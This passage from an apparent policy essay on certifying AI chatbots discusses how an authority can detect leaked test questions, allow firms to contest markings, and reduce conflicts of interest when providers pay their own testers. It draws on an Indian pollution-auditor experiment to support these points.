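The authority can also check for leaked questions by mixing old and new ones. Suppose the chatbot answers 291 of 300 previously used questions correctly, and 273 of 300 new ones. The gap of six percentage points is about three times the expected random variation. The authority should first check whether the new questions are harder, either by having lawyers compare the two sets or by testing a model that cannot have seen either. If difficulty does not explain the gap, the authority should retire the old set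 and use only the result from the new one.

If the questions stay secret, the firm cannot contest how its answers were marked. A firm that loses its certificate over 30 wrong answers has a legitimate interest in knowing whether the lawyers marked them correctly, since published benchmarks often contain faulty answer keys. As a reasonable compromise, the authority could disclose the failed questions after its decision and never use them again. It would then have to keep paying for new questions. Collecting them is cheap for an agency whose case handlers type thousands of queries a month, and most of the expense is in the marking.

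### Who pays the tester

Under most of these arrangements, the company that wants the certificate also pays for it. A provider that assesses itself pays its own staff to do so, and one that needs a notified body chooses and hires it. A tester who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

An experiment on factory pollution shows how large this effect can be. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported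 that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It also dealt with a physical quantity, which a second instrument can measure, whereas two lawyers may honestly disagree about an answer. But every part of the new system could be applied to language models. Providers could pay into a fund according to their sales, and the authority could assign a testing laboratory at random. For the benefits chatbot, a second group of lawyers could mark 30 of the 300 answers again without seeing the first marks, which would take about half an hour at one answer a minute. The authority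 could stop using a laboratory whose marks were repeatedly too generous.
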